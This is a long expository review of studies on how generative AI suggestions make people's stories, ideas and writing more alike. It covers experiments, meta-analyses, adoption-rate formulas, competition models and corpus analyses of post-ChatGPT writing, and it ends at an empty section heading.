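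Scientists have incentives both to differ from one another and to conform. The first person to report a discovery gets most of the credit, so scientists gain little by repeating a rival's result. But they also have to persuade reviewers that their work is sound and important, which is easier with a familiar dataset and references to famous papers. A field can therefore become more uniform in its tools and starting points while its members still compete to reach different conclusions. Counts of citations and datasets would detect the uniformity but might miss the differences in conclusions.

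A reward for being different is also of limited use to people who can't see what others are doing. Before 2000, an American company already had good reason not to develop a lock that a rival had invented, but it might not learn of the invention for years if the rival had applied for a patent only in the United States.

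## Experiments in which people draw ideas from the same AI model

Someone who asks a chatbot for an idea can't see what it suggests to everyone else. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports one of the first experiments on how such suggestions affect a whole pool of work. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third of the writers worked alone. Another third could get one three-sentence story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text). The rest could ask for up to five ideas.

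Nearly nine in ten of the writers who had the button used it. For each topic, the button always sent GPT-4 the same request, and writers couldn't copy and paste the result. Another 600 people each read six stories and rated them from 1 to 9, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. Access to one idea raised the average novelty rating by 5%, and access to five raised it by 8%. Readers also found the stories in the five-idea group better written and more enjoyable, but no funnier.

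Before they began, the writers took a quick creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. Those who scored low gained most from the AI ideas. When they had access to five ideas, their stories were 11% more novel and up to 27% better written, which brought them level with those of the high scorers, to whom the ideas made little difference.

### How much more alike the stories were

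To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser computed an embedding for each story and averaged the embeddings of all the other stories in its group. A story's score was its cosine similarity to this average, multiplied by 100, so a higher score means the story was more like the rest of its group. The average score was 0.87 points higher in the one-idea group than among people who worked alone, and 0.72 points higher in the five-idea group.

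In a large pool, a typical item's similarity to the average is roughly the square root of the typical similarity between two items. For example, if two typical stories have a similarity of 0.64, each has a similarity of about 0.8 to the average. A rise of 0.87 points in similarity to the average therefore means that similarity between pairs of stories rose by less than two points.

The embedding gives high scores to almost everything, so these rises look smaller than they are. Even stories by people who had seen no AI ideas scored about 83 for similarity to randomly chosen AI ideas on the same topic. When the unaided stories were compared with their own group's average, their scores spanned 8.1 points, and the rises were 11% and 9% of that range. The standard deviation is a better measure of spread, because the range depends only on the two most extreme stories. The published p-value and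 the group sizes imply that the rise in the five-idea group was a little over 0.4 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a random story from the five-idea group would be closer to its group's centre than a random unaided story would be to its own about 62% of the time.

### Results that differ

These writers may have converged simply because they had help, whether or not it came from an AI. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) therefore compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with advice such as "Turn it upside down". The researchers analysed the ideas of 33 people who used both. One task was to make a stuffed animal more fun to play with, and another was to imagine what would happen if a great fog hid everything except people's feet.

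People had more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards and described them in more detail, but different people's ideas were more alike. Each person's ideas were about as varied with either tool. Anderson and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had given different people similar ideas, rather than making each person dwell on a single one. For example, one person might get ten varied suggestions for the stuffed animal, but the next person would get many of the same ten. The sample of 33 people was too small to rule out a modest change in the variety of each person's ideas.

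Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues got a different result in a larger experiment, published in 2025, with more than 800 people. Participants saw several ideas for using an everyday object and then added one of their own, which the researchers showed to later participants in the same condition. The examples came only from earlier participants in some conditions, and included either a few or many ideas from ChatGPT in others. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse and made that diversity grow faster, but did not make individual ideas more creative. Seeing a few had no such effect.

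Different baselines may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Doshi and Hauser compared people who had AI ideas with people who worked alone, whereas everyone in Ashkinaze's experiment saw examples. If the participants in a chain have been showing one another boats, a castle suggested by ChatGPT adds variety. But if a hundred people each consult ChatGPT separately, many of them may use the same suggestion.

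### Two estimates of the average effect

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that people's ideas are more alike when they use AI, but their estimates of the effect differ. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, reviewed 28 studies and estimated that people who work with AI are 0.27 standard deviations more creative and that their ideas are 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found only a small effect. The conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports this effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If one story written with AI and one written without it were chosen at random, the AI-assisted story would be closer to its group's centre 73% of the time with an effect of 0.86,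 and 59% of the time with an effect of 0.334.

The larger estimate comes from only four of the 28 studies, because the others didn't measure diversity. Those four supplied six results from 1,017 people. One of them compared people's stories with stories written by 60 AI models, rather than comparing people who had AI help with people who didn't. The six results varied widely. When Holzner and colleagues left out the most extreme one, the estimate fell from 0.86 to 0.66, which closed about two-fifths of the gap between the two meta-analyses.

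The reviews also differed in which studies they included. Holzner and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025 and accepted only experiments in which different people worked with and without AI, which excludes designs like Anderson's. De Rooij and Biskjaer searched until early 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that De Rooij and Biskjaer also included comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools came into wide use, which showed a small reduction in diversity. They found the strongest effect when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and a weaker one when people listed uses for a paperclip. An average over more kinds of task can therefore easily be lower.

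The size of the reported effect also depends on how researchers compute similarity, because both reviews express differences in standard deviations. A story's average similarity to a hundred others varies less by chance than its similarity to one other. The average therefore has a smaller standard deviation, so the same change in the stories produces a larger reported effect.

Holzner and colleagues used a model that treated the six results as independent and gave each about a sixth of the weight, which is why one extreme result could move the average so far. De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which accounts for the tendency of results from the same study to be similar, so a study that reports ten measures doesn't count as ten studies. This adjustment doesn't necessarily make the average smaller, so the choice of studies and outcomes probably matters more than the model. The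 estimate of 0.334 is the better guide to the literature as a whole, but the effect on a particular task could be much larger or smaller.

### Who comes up with the idea

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the AI contributed at the start, when a suggestion can determine what the whole story is about. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether the timing of the AI's contribution matters. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to write metaphors for a boring class, a disgusting meal, a terrible film and a messy room by completing sentences such as "It feels like ___. This is because ___". One group worked alone. Another saw five metaphors from OpenAI's GPT-4o before writing. The third group wrote their own metaphors first, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain them.

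The table gives the average similarity of a metaphor to the centre of its pool, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI metaphors clearly reduced the variety of metaphors in the pool, while AI explanations had no clear effect on it. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, the third group's texts were also more alike than those of people who worked alone. These writers kept their own ideas but expressed them in more similar ways.

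Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers, perhaps because they could draw on images from 34 other languages. AI metaphors seemed to remove most of this advantage, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. In the two AI groups, non-native speakers could also work with GPT-4o in their own language and have it translate the result. The 84 people who did so produced the most varied metaphors, but because they chose this option, they may have differed from the others in other ways.

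The AI metaphors benefited individual writers. Raters who didn't know which writers had used AI judged the AI group's metaphors more fitting and better explained. They also judged the metaphors of native speakers who used AI more novel and surprising, and this gain was largest among the weakest metaphors.

Dong and Yakura argue that if sharing one model makes people's ideas less varied, using models from different companies would not restore the variety. Their experiment didn't test this, because all the writers used GPT-4o. The argument relies partly on simulations in which three models from different companies wrote metaphors while playing the parts of the real participants, with the same ages, education and first languages. Each model's pool of metaphors was less varied than every human pool. The most varied, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 75% as varied as the pool from people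 who worked alone. Dong and Yakura also cite research on whether different models give similar answers.

The simulations show that each model is repetitive on its own, but they don't show how varied a mixture of the models' ideas would be. If half the ideas in a large pool come from one model and half from another, half of all pairs contain one idea from each model. So if one model keeps producing castles and the other keeps producing boats, people who use both will produce a more varied pool than people who all use the first, but using both adds no variety if both keep producing castles.

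In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) added people to a writing process that AI mostly carried out, reversing the usual arrangement. Each story passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. At each stage, the writer or reviewer saw only the writing prompt and the work from the stage before. For some stories, a different person did each job, and for others, GPT-4 Turbo did them all.

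Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.4. But the AI stories were less diverse, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.53 for the human stories on a scale where 0 means that all the stories for a prompt are identical. For one prompt, two separate AI chains produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Li and colleagues examined the changes at each stage and found that people often removed or transformed parts of the story, while the AI mostly reworded the existing text or added detail.

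Giving one job to people could make the AI stories more varied, depending on the job. When people only reviewed, the final stories had a diversity of 0.21, hardly more than the all-AI stories, apparently because the AI rarely took their advice. Diversity was 0.28 when people wrote the draft, 0.36 when they planned the story and 0.40 when they revised it.

The AI's revisions removed some of the variety that people had put into drafts, but less of the variety they had put into plans. People who revised worked last, so no AI could undo their changes. They also worked on each story twice, while planners worked on it once, so the two jobs are hard to compare. The revisers' stories had the lowest average rating of the four arrangements, 4.5, though the differences among the four may be due to chance. Li and colleagues recommend having people do the planning, because it added variety while the stories'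 ratings stayed close to those of the all-AI stories.

Both studies suggest that an AI system narrows a pool of ideas less when people decide what the work is about. But Dong and Yakura used GPT-4o, which was already old when they ran their experiment in March 2026, and Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, which is even older. A current model might narrow the pool by a different amount.

### After people stop using AI

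If people's ideas are alike only because a chatbot gave them similar suggestions, the likeness should disappear when they stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When ChatGPT is gone*. Every day for a week, 61 students did two creative tasks, listing uses for an everyday object and improving a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. From the second day to the sixth, 31 of them used ChatGPT. Everyone worked without it on the first and last days, and again about a month later, when the task was to find uses for a sponge.

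ChatGPT improved the students' work while they had it, but by the seventh day they were doing about as well as the others. (For the task a month later, the paper's text reports no difference in novelty, but one of its tables lists a significant one.) The similarity among the ChatGPT group's ideas lasted longer than the improvement. On the first day, the average similarity of ideas was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other. A month after the experiment, when nobody was using ChatGPT, it was 0.39 and 0.33.

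The effect lasted surprisingly long for five days of use, and it needs a larger test. As in Baten's experiment, the result may be less certain than the low p-value suggests if the analysis treated each pair of people as independent.

In an experiment in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), an AI gave people strategies for finding ideas, and their ideas were less diverse both while they had this help and afterwards. This suggests that people may learn a way of approaching problems from an AI, not just remember its suggestions. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that ideas remain more alike after the help ends, but only a few of the studies in their review had tested this.

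### Fixation or a repetitive source

The narrowing has two obvious explanations. People may become fixated on the suggestion they see, like the students whose creatures grew tails, or the AI may give different people similar suggestions. Narrowing usually requires both, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two people who work alone have the same idea 2% of the time, and half of all people adopt whatever a chatbot suggests. If the chatbot gives two people the same suggestion 20% of the time, the chance that they end up with the same idea is ¼ × 20% + ¾ × 2%, or 6.5%. But if it gives them the same suggestion only 2% of the time, the chance stays at 2%, even if everybody adopts its suggestions.

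There is good evidence that seeing an AI's ideas draws people's work towards them, and that AI ideas are less diverse than people's. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by people with access to AI ideas were about four points closer to those ideas than unaided stories were to randomly chosen ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than people's in all five datasets it examined, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations.

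Fixation alone can't explain why the all-AI chains produced such similar stories, because those chains included no people who could become fixated. People also weren't completely bound by what the AI gave them. When Li and colleagues had people write drafts from AI plans, those drafts varied much more than the AI's own. Anderson found that ideas were more alike between people but not within each person's list, which also fits a repetitive source better than fixation on a single example.

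None of these experiments held the quality of the suggestions constant and varied only how often different people got the same one, which would be a more direct test. Doshi and Hauser's button may have made GPT-4 unusually repetitive, because it sent an identical request for everyone with the same topic. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues more broadly that much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people hardly interact with the AI, whereas in real life they can question it and ask for changes. However, the people in Anderson's experiment used the ordinary version of ChatGPT, and their ideas still converged.

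In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, Mikeda (2026) argues that people fail to avoid an AI's usual suggestions because they get plenty of practice at judging whether its answers are well written, but almost none at judging whether other people would get the same answers. She argues that the AI's repetitiveness doesn't explain this failure. Mikeda offers no new data, but her theory fits the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, which asked participants for ideas that nobody else would think of. The participants had a reason to avoid ChatGPT's most common suggestions but no way to tell which ones they were. Mikeda and Anderson's team both propose telling users which suggestions are common.

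## How diversity changes as more people use the same source

Most chatbot experiments compare a group that has no AI help with one in which everyone can get it. Outside the laboratory, only some people use a given tool. Nguyen and colleagues derived a formula for how collective diversity changes with the adoption rate, which is the share of people who use the tool.

Suppose a share x of a large population uses the tool, and pick two people at random. The chance that neither uses it is (1 − x)², the chance that both do is x², and the chance that only one does is 2x(1 − x). Collective diversity is the average difference between two people's work, so

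D(x) = (1 − x)²U + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M.

Here U is the average difference between two unaided pieces of work, A is the difference between two assisted pieces, and M is the difference between an assisted piece and an unaided one.

Suppose U is 0.60, A is 0.40 and M is 0.62. Diversity is 0.602 when one person in ten uses the tool, 0.56 when half do and 0.40 when everyone does. It rises slightly at first because the early users have ideas that other people lack, which is also why the spread of tails among the students' creatures in Smith's experiment added variety. With one user in ten, only 1% of pairs consist of two users, so the similarity between users' work has little effect. As the tool spreads, such pairs become common and diversity falls.

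Diversity rises at first only if M is larger than U. In this example, it peaks when 8% of people use the tool and returns to its starting level when one in six do. If M were 0.80, diversity would peak at 0.67 when a third of people used the tool, and would stay above its starting level until two-thirds did. A repetitive source can therefore add variety even when more than half of people use it, if its ideas are different enough from everyone else's.

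The formula is simple arithmetic, and it holds for any source as long as U, A and M stay the same while adoption grows. But they may change, because people who never use a chatbot still read what its users write and may borrow from it.

### Copying, editing and borrowing ideas

Nguyen and colleagues measured these quantities for several ways of using AI. People proposed hypotheses, for example about why students at one school sing in the hallways more than students at another, or wrote stories of three to five sentences around words such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The researchers used four tasks of each kind and collected about 50 answers per task in each condition. They first used a single model, Qwen3.

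Copying the model's answers improved quality the most and saved the most time, but also reduced diversity most steeply. When everyone edited an AI draft, or had the AI finish a draft of their own, diversity was higher than with copying but lower than without AI. Having the AI finish a person's own draft produced better work than editing an AI draft, but saved hardly any time.

Using the AI only for ideas harmed diversity least. The model offered phrases of three to five words, and people wrote the answers themselves. When everyone used the AI this way, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people without AI, and their stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing, diversity was lower for both hypotheses and stories.

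This seems to conflict with the experiments by Dong and Yakura and by Li and colleagues, in which AI reduced diversity less when people decided what the work was about. The size of the suggestion may explain the difference. A phrase of a few words leaves most of the idea to the writer, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers received a three-sentence plot. People in the newer experiment could also ask for more ideas whenever they liked. Since embeddings reflect tone as well as meaning, an AI's prose style may also have made different ideas look more alike than they were.

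The researchers then replaced the single model with a mixture of five, which answered as randomly chosen personas, such as a fan of crime novels who lives in Washington. This increased diversity most when people only copied. The increase equaled 44% of the diversity of unaided work for hypotheses and 46% for stories. When people took only ideas from the AI, the change was −2% for hypotheses and +8% for stories. More than half of the gain in copied work came from the personas, and the rest came from adding the other four models. In several cases, diversity with the mixture was highest when only some people used the AI, as the formula allows.

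In a separate check on two of the hypothesis tasks, three people sorted batches of 20 answers by the idea each expressed, without knowing where the answers came from. This check used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the single model and a mixture of ten other models.

| Source of the 20 answers | Different hypotheses, as counted by people | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Copied from one model | 1.8 | 1.8 |
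| Copied from ten models with personas | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| People with ideas from one model | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| People with ideas from ten models with personas | 8.5 | 6.6 |

With only ten batches, the small differences in the table may be due to chance, but diversity clearly collapses when everyone copies one model.

### Predicting the effect of a new tool

Participants in the main experiment did not choose whether to use AI. The researchers simulated each adoption rate by mixing answers from people who had worked alone with answers from the assisted group. These simulations could mislead, because people who accept AI help may differ from those who decline it.

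They therefore ran a smaller study in which people could choose, with 50 participants for each way of working. Half chose to copy, and the group's diversity was 84% of the unaided level, compared with the 83% predicted by mixing. For editing AI drafts, diversity was 94%, compared with a predicted 91%, and for taking ideas it was 105%, compared with a predicted 104%. Mixing was less accurate for quality, which it overestimated in all three cases.

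The result for copying also shows that diversity falls slowly at first. When half the participants copied GPT-5.4, the group lost about a sixth of its diversity. In the check with the 20-answer batches, where every answer came from that model, the loss was two-thirds. If AI answers differ from people's as much as people's differ from one another, the formula implies a loss of less than 1% when one person in ten copies. A survey early in a tool's spread could easily miss a loss that small.

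Nguyen and colleagues also fitted their equations to nine arrangements and then tried to predict the diversity curve for one they had not yet used. An equation that used only the adoption rate and the diversity of unaided work had an average error of 0.031, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Adding the diversity of the AI's answers and their distance from people's answers reduced the error to 0.022, and adding an estimate of the AI's influence on the finished work reduced it further, to 0.016.

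Influence here means the share of AI answers in whichever mixture of AI and unaided answers best resembles the assisted work. If that share is one half, a population in which everyone uses the tool is about as diverse as one in which half the people copy it. So a tool that many people use lightly can have the same effect on diversity as one that a few people copy. These predictions were for new combinations of AI and way of working on the same eight tasks, so they don't show how well the equations would work on a new task.

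### When other users make an idea less valuable

The formula describes the population, but someone deciding whether to use a chatbot may care more about whether other users will have the same idea. Azad and Baten try to estimate this risk from the model's answers alone. Their measure of excess crowding, Δ, is the average likeness of two of the model's answers minus the average likeness of two unaided people's answers, or zero if the difference is negative. For GPT-5.4's smartphone slogans, Δ = 0.93 − 0.60 = 0.33. The ratio of the model's diversity to people's, ρ, is 18% for the same slogans.

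They then treat Δ as the extra chance that any one other user has an idea too close to yours. If X other people use the model, the chance that none of them does is roughly exp(−XΔ). If a distinctive idea is worth γ, the expected loss is

γ(1 − exp(−XΔ)).

With a Δ of 0.02 and 50 other users, XΔ is 1 and the user loses 63% of the value of distinctiveness. Unless Δ is exactly zero, the loss approaches 100% as the number of users grows. The measured values of Δ were between 0.13 and 0.33, for which the formula gives a loss of 73% to 96% with only ten other users.

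These losses are probably too high. The formula treats a likeness score as a probability, but two slogans with a score of 0.93 may still serve two companies well. It also treats every idea as equally likely to be duplicated. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are the same idea, a castle, and the other half are all different, while unaided people never repeat one another. Two answers match a quarter of the time, so Δ is 0.25, and with ten other users the formula gives a loss of 92%. The actual average loss is about 50%, because almost everyone who gets the castle shares it with another user, while the other answers are never repeated.

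The ratios are useful even if the formula is too pessimistic, because a developer can calculate them before releasing a tool. Fifty answers per task were enough for stable estimates. The table shows each model's ratio with a plain prompt, then with a prompt that also assigned the model one of 32 personality profiles.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 37% → 62% | 49% → 70% | 45% → 72% |
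| Unusual uses for objects | 53% → 51% | 31% → 74% | 65% → 77% |
| Smartphone slogans | 18% → 93% | 67% → 96% | 66% → 93% |

No model was the most repetitive on every task, so a single diversity score would be a poor guide to any particular use. The personality profiles helped in eight of the nine cases, sometimes greatly. Azad and Baten didn't test whether the more varied answers were as good, or whether people who used them would produce more varied work. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with deliberately varied plot ideas and found that this can reduce homogenisation in people's work.

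### Why each user gains and the pool pays

Suppose a chatbot makes any inventor's toy 5 points better, a distinctive toy is worth 10 points, and Δ is 0.02. Under Azad and Baten's formula, an inventor gains by using the chatbot as long as no more than 34 others do. If inventors keep joining as long as they gain by it, 35 will use the chatbot, and crowding will reduce each one's gain to less than 0.1 points. If only 16 used it, each would gain 2.4 points. But a seventeenth inventor would gain 2.26 points by joining, while the other 16 would lose a combined 2.35 points.

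These inventors take crowding into account. If 100 of them looked only at the 5-point improvement and all used the chatbot, each would end up 3.6 points worse off than without it. If Mikeda is right that users rarely notice this kind of overlap, real users are more like the inventors who ignore crowding. She calls collective diversity a public good and the situation a social dilemma, in which choices that are sensible for each person leave everyone worse off. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a similar dilemma in which widespread use makes the AI itself worse.

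People may also accept similar work to save effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents a model in which each person wants work that suits their own taste, but explaining that taste to an AI takes time. In the model, someone with common tastes accepts the AI's first answer, someone with less common tastes explains a little and settles for a compromise, and someone with very unusual tastes works alone. Those in the middle, who are unusual enough to dislike the standard answer but not unusual enough to give up on the AI, end up with work that is furthest from what they wanted.

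When everyone in this model uses the AI, their work varies less than their tastes. The option of working without AI preserves some variety, but less for tasks that are very laborious without it, such as making detailed images.

### When wanting to be different helps

Competition could correct the problem if people lose money by producing the same thing as their rivals. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, analyses this possibility with a model that applies to two toymakers who use the same chatbot. Suppose demand for castles is worth 3 and demand for boats is worth 2, and if both make the same toy, they split its sales. A toymaker without a rival would always make castles. With a rival, each does best to make castles with a probability p at which both toys pay equally well:

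3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2).

This gives p = 4/5, so the toymakers make different toys 32% of the time. Total sales would be highest if each chose castles only 3/5 of the time, and their toys would then differ 48% of the time. Competition thus creates variety, but less than would maximize total sales, because a toymaker who switches to castles counts his own sales but not the sales he takes from his rival.

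Raghavan proves that this holds generally in his model. Variety increases with more competitors or a heavier penalty for duplication, though it usually stays below the ideal amount. The total value produced is always at least half of the best possible. If duplicates earn nothing, the producers' choices match the ideal.

He tested the theory by having language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. In most of his tests, players who gave the same answer shared the point instead. Playing alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 only 68%. With enough players, Phi-3.5 did better because it could give more different valid answers. Competition can therefore favour a tool that does worse on an ordinary test. These models are small and old, but a test that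 scores one answer at a time would miss the same difference in newer ones.

People also respond to such rewards, though less completely. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* describes two experiments, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches for a camera. Half of the participants could use AI. Some participants were paid for being original compared with the others, and the rest for technical quality. Among AI users, the reward for originality clearly increased the diversity of the pitches. It seemed to do the same for the stories, but that difference could be due to chance. In both experiments, the AI users' writing remained less diverse than that of people who wrote alone.

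AI users who were paid for originality kept consulting the AI but used less of its text, and their work was slightly weaker technically. In the story experiment, they spent up to 50% longer writing prompts without a matching gain in diversity, which suggests that their own edits added more diversity than their prompts did. People who knew AI tools well relied on them more, and their work was more alike.

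A reward can't help when producers lose nothing by duplicating each other's work. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. A problem is just as useful to one class if another school sets the same one, so the teachers have no reason to vary their prompts. In other cases, duplication hurts people who don't pay for the work. Someone who reads many free stories may get bored when the plots repeat, but no single writer loses anything as a result.

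Even people who value distinctiveness may converge. Smaldino and Epstein (2014), in *Social Conformity Despite Individual Preferences for Distinctiveness*, model people who want to differ from the average by a fixed multiple of the population's current spread. In an office full of black suits, a dark grey one is enough to stand out. If everyone wants to stand out equally and in the same direction, they all move towards the same point. If each person covers a tenth of the distance in every round, the spread falls to 12% of its original size after 20 rounds. As the spread shrinks, smaller differences satisfy everyone. Variety lasts if people's preferences differ and they also want to keep some minimum distance from the average, however alike the others have become.

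Being different also requires up-to-date knowledge of what others are doing. *The hipster effect* (Touboul, 2014) models people who want to avoid the majority's choice but learn of it too late. They all make the same choice, discover this, and switch together to another. Chatbot users could do the same if they all heard that castles were overdone and asked for boats instead.

Mikeda and Anderson's team propose showing users how common an answer is, which would at least let them see the problem. In *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), a study of a tool for making such agreement visible, 10 of 16 participants said the experience had changed how they thought about AI-generated content. One said they had "never thought about consensus before". But if every user sees the same warning and moves to the same next-best answer, the warning becomes another common source. A tool could avoid this by steering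 different users toward different answers.

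## Writing and research since chatbots came into wide use

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so researchers can compare what people wrote before that date with what they have written since. This comparison can cover people's own work over several years, which short experiments can't. But people chose whether to use AI, and much else changed in the same period.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California asked whether writing styles had become more alike. The study was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It used more than 880,000 texts, about 778,000 of which formed a monthly record, starting in 2018, of stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, local news articles from the website Patch, and computer science abstracts.

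The researchers scored each text on five features of complexity, such as how many words appear only once and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They then calculated how much the scores varied among each month's texts. Complexity is only part of style, since a sarcastic writer and a solemn one can have the same scores.

### A change in the trend

Variety may already have been falling before ChatGPT's launch, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Sourati and colleagues fitted a straight line to the months before the launch, then tested for a sudden jump at the launch and a change in slope afterwards. If variety had just kept falling at the same rate, they would have found neither.

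The results in the table are apparently in standard deviations of each monthly series. The paper describes time as measured in months, but its standard errors make sense only if the slopes are per day, so the yearly figures are converted from daily slopes.

| | Yearly trend before ChatGPT | Jump at the launch | Yearly trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | −0.3 | −0.04 | −0.8 |
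| Reddit stories | −0.1 | +0.42 | −0.8 |
| Patch news articles | +0.1 | −1.41 | −0.7 |

The paper concludes that variety dropped sharply at the launch and then kept declining, and Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, repeats this. But only Patch had a clear drop at the launch. The jumps in the other two series could easily be due to chance, and Reddit's was upwards. A sudden drop is also unexpected, since people took up chatbots gradually. Something else, such as a change in who wrote for Patch, may have caused its drop.

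The evidence for a continuing decline is better. The slope became more negative in all three series. For Patch, where the data end a year after the launch, the change was only just larger than chance might produce.

Anything else that began to affect writing in late 2022 would produce the same change in slope. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each month's text came from AI, using a detector that flags text whose words a language model can easily predict. They then used a Granger causality test to check whether past AI use helped to predict changes in variety beyond what past variety alone could predict. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the Patch articles, which had shown a large drop at the launch.

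Despite its name, this test can't rule out a third factor that affects AI use first and variety later. The Reddit result also relies on a model that uses 20 past months of each series, so 41 coefficients have to be estimated from 62 months of data. A model that flexible can pick up accidental patterns. The Patch test used even less data, so its failure to find a link is weak evidence that none exists.

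### Similar style and similar ideas

Sourati and colleagues also ran an experiment in which three AI models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, asking them, for example, to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The variation in complexity fell by 21% to 50% in the cases where it clearly fell, but it seemed to rise in one case, when Meta's Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

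The meaning changed little. In 87% of comparisons, the embeddings of the original and the rewritten text had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit texts and judged the two texts in almost every pair to be very similar in content.

This experiment found that meaning survived, but it can't show whether people's ideas have become more alike since 2022, because the writers had chosen their ideas before the AI rewrote their texts. If a hundred residents each write to the council about a different problem and have a chatbot polish the letter, the letters will sound alike but still cover a hundred problems. If the residents instead ask the chatbot what the council should fix, the letters may cover only ten. A measure of style could give the same result in both cases.

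Style still carries information about the author. In a further test, programs that guess an author's traits from a text did worse after an AI had rewritten it. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, their average score for age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, just above the 0.24 expected from random guesses. The errors were also skewed. For example, the programs became more likely to label Republicans as Democrats. The rewriting models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, all now old, and newer ones may preserve more or less of a writer's style.

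*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. It finds that vocabulary has become richer, by 19% on one measure, while sentence lengths vary as much as before. These measures describe variety within a paper, so the results are compatible with the finding that writing has become more uniform. If every author starts to use the same wider vocabulary, each paper becomes more varied while the papers become more alike. Sourati and colleagues' data fit this pattern, because average complexity rose while its variation from text to text fell.

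The CHI study also compared papers with one another, and by this measure their similarity did rise. From 2021 to 2025, papers shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than in the preceding decade, even when the researchers left out words that AI models favour. But that period starts almost two years before ChatGPT, so AI may not account for all the increase.

*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* covers 372,793 applicants to four American universities. After ChatGPT's release, the wording of their essays became more varied while the ideas became more alike, both within an essay and between applicants.

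### Favourite words

Some words are much more common in AI writing than in human writing, so they can help trace AI's influence. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for such words in online news. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences per language, all from 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the ones the journalists had written. In English, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'.

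Juzek then checked how often real news used the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while the frequency of words that the model and the journalists had used equally often fell by an average of 4.5%. The overused words rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese.

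The overused words also had similar meanings across languages. Verbs like "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the most overused in 24 languages, and adjectives like "innovative" in 18. German and Indonesian newspapers could therefore be using the same habits of expression in different languages.

Juzek cautions that this doesn't mean the languages are becoming more similar overall. It also doesn't show that news articles in one language are becoming more alike, because a rare word can add variety at first as it becomes more common, like the tails on the students' creatures. The wording of articles can also change without changing what they report, as when a journalist writes that a minister "emphasized" something rather than "said" it.

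The cause is uncertain too. Some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before 2022, and the mix of news sites in the collection changed from year to year in ways that Juzek couldn't control for. The comparison words only partly solve this problem, since a news site that closes may have had its own preferred words.

### More papers, and more similar ones

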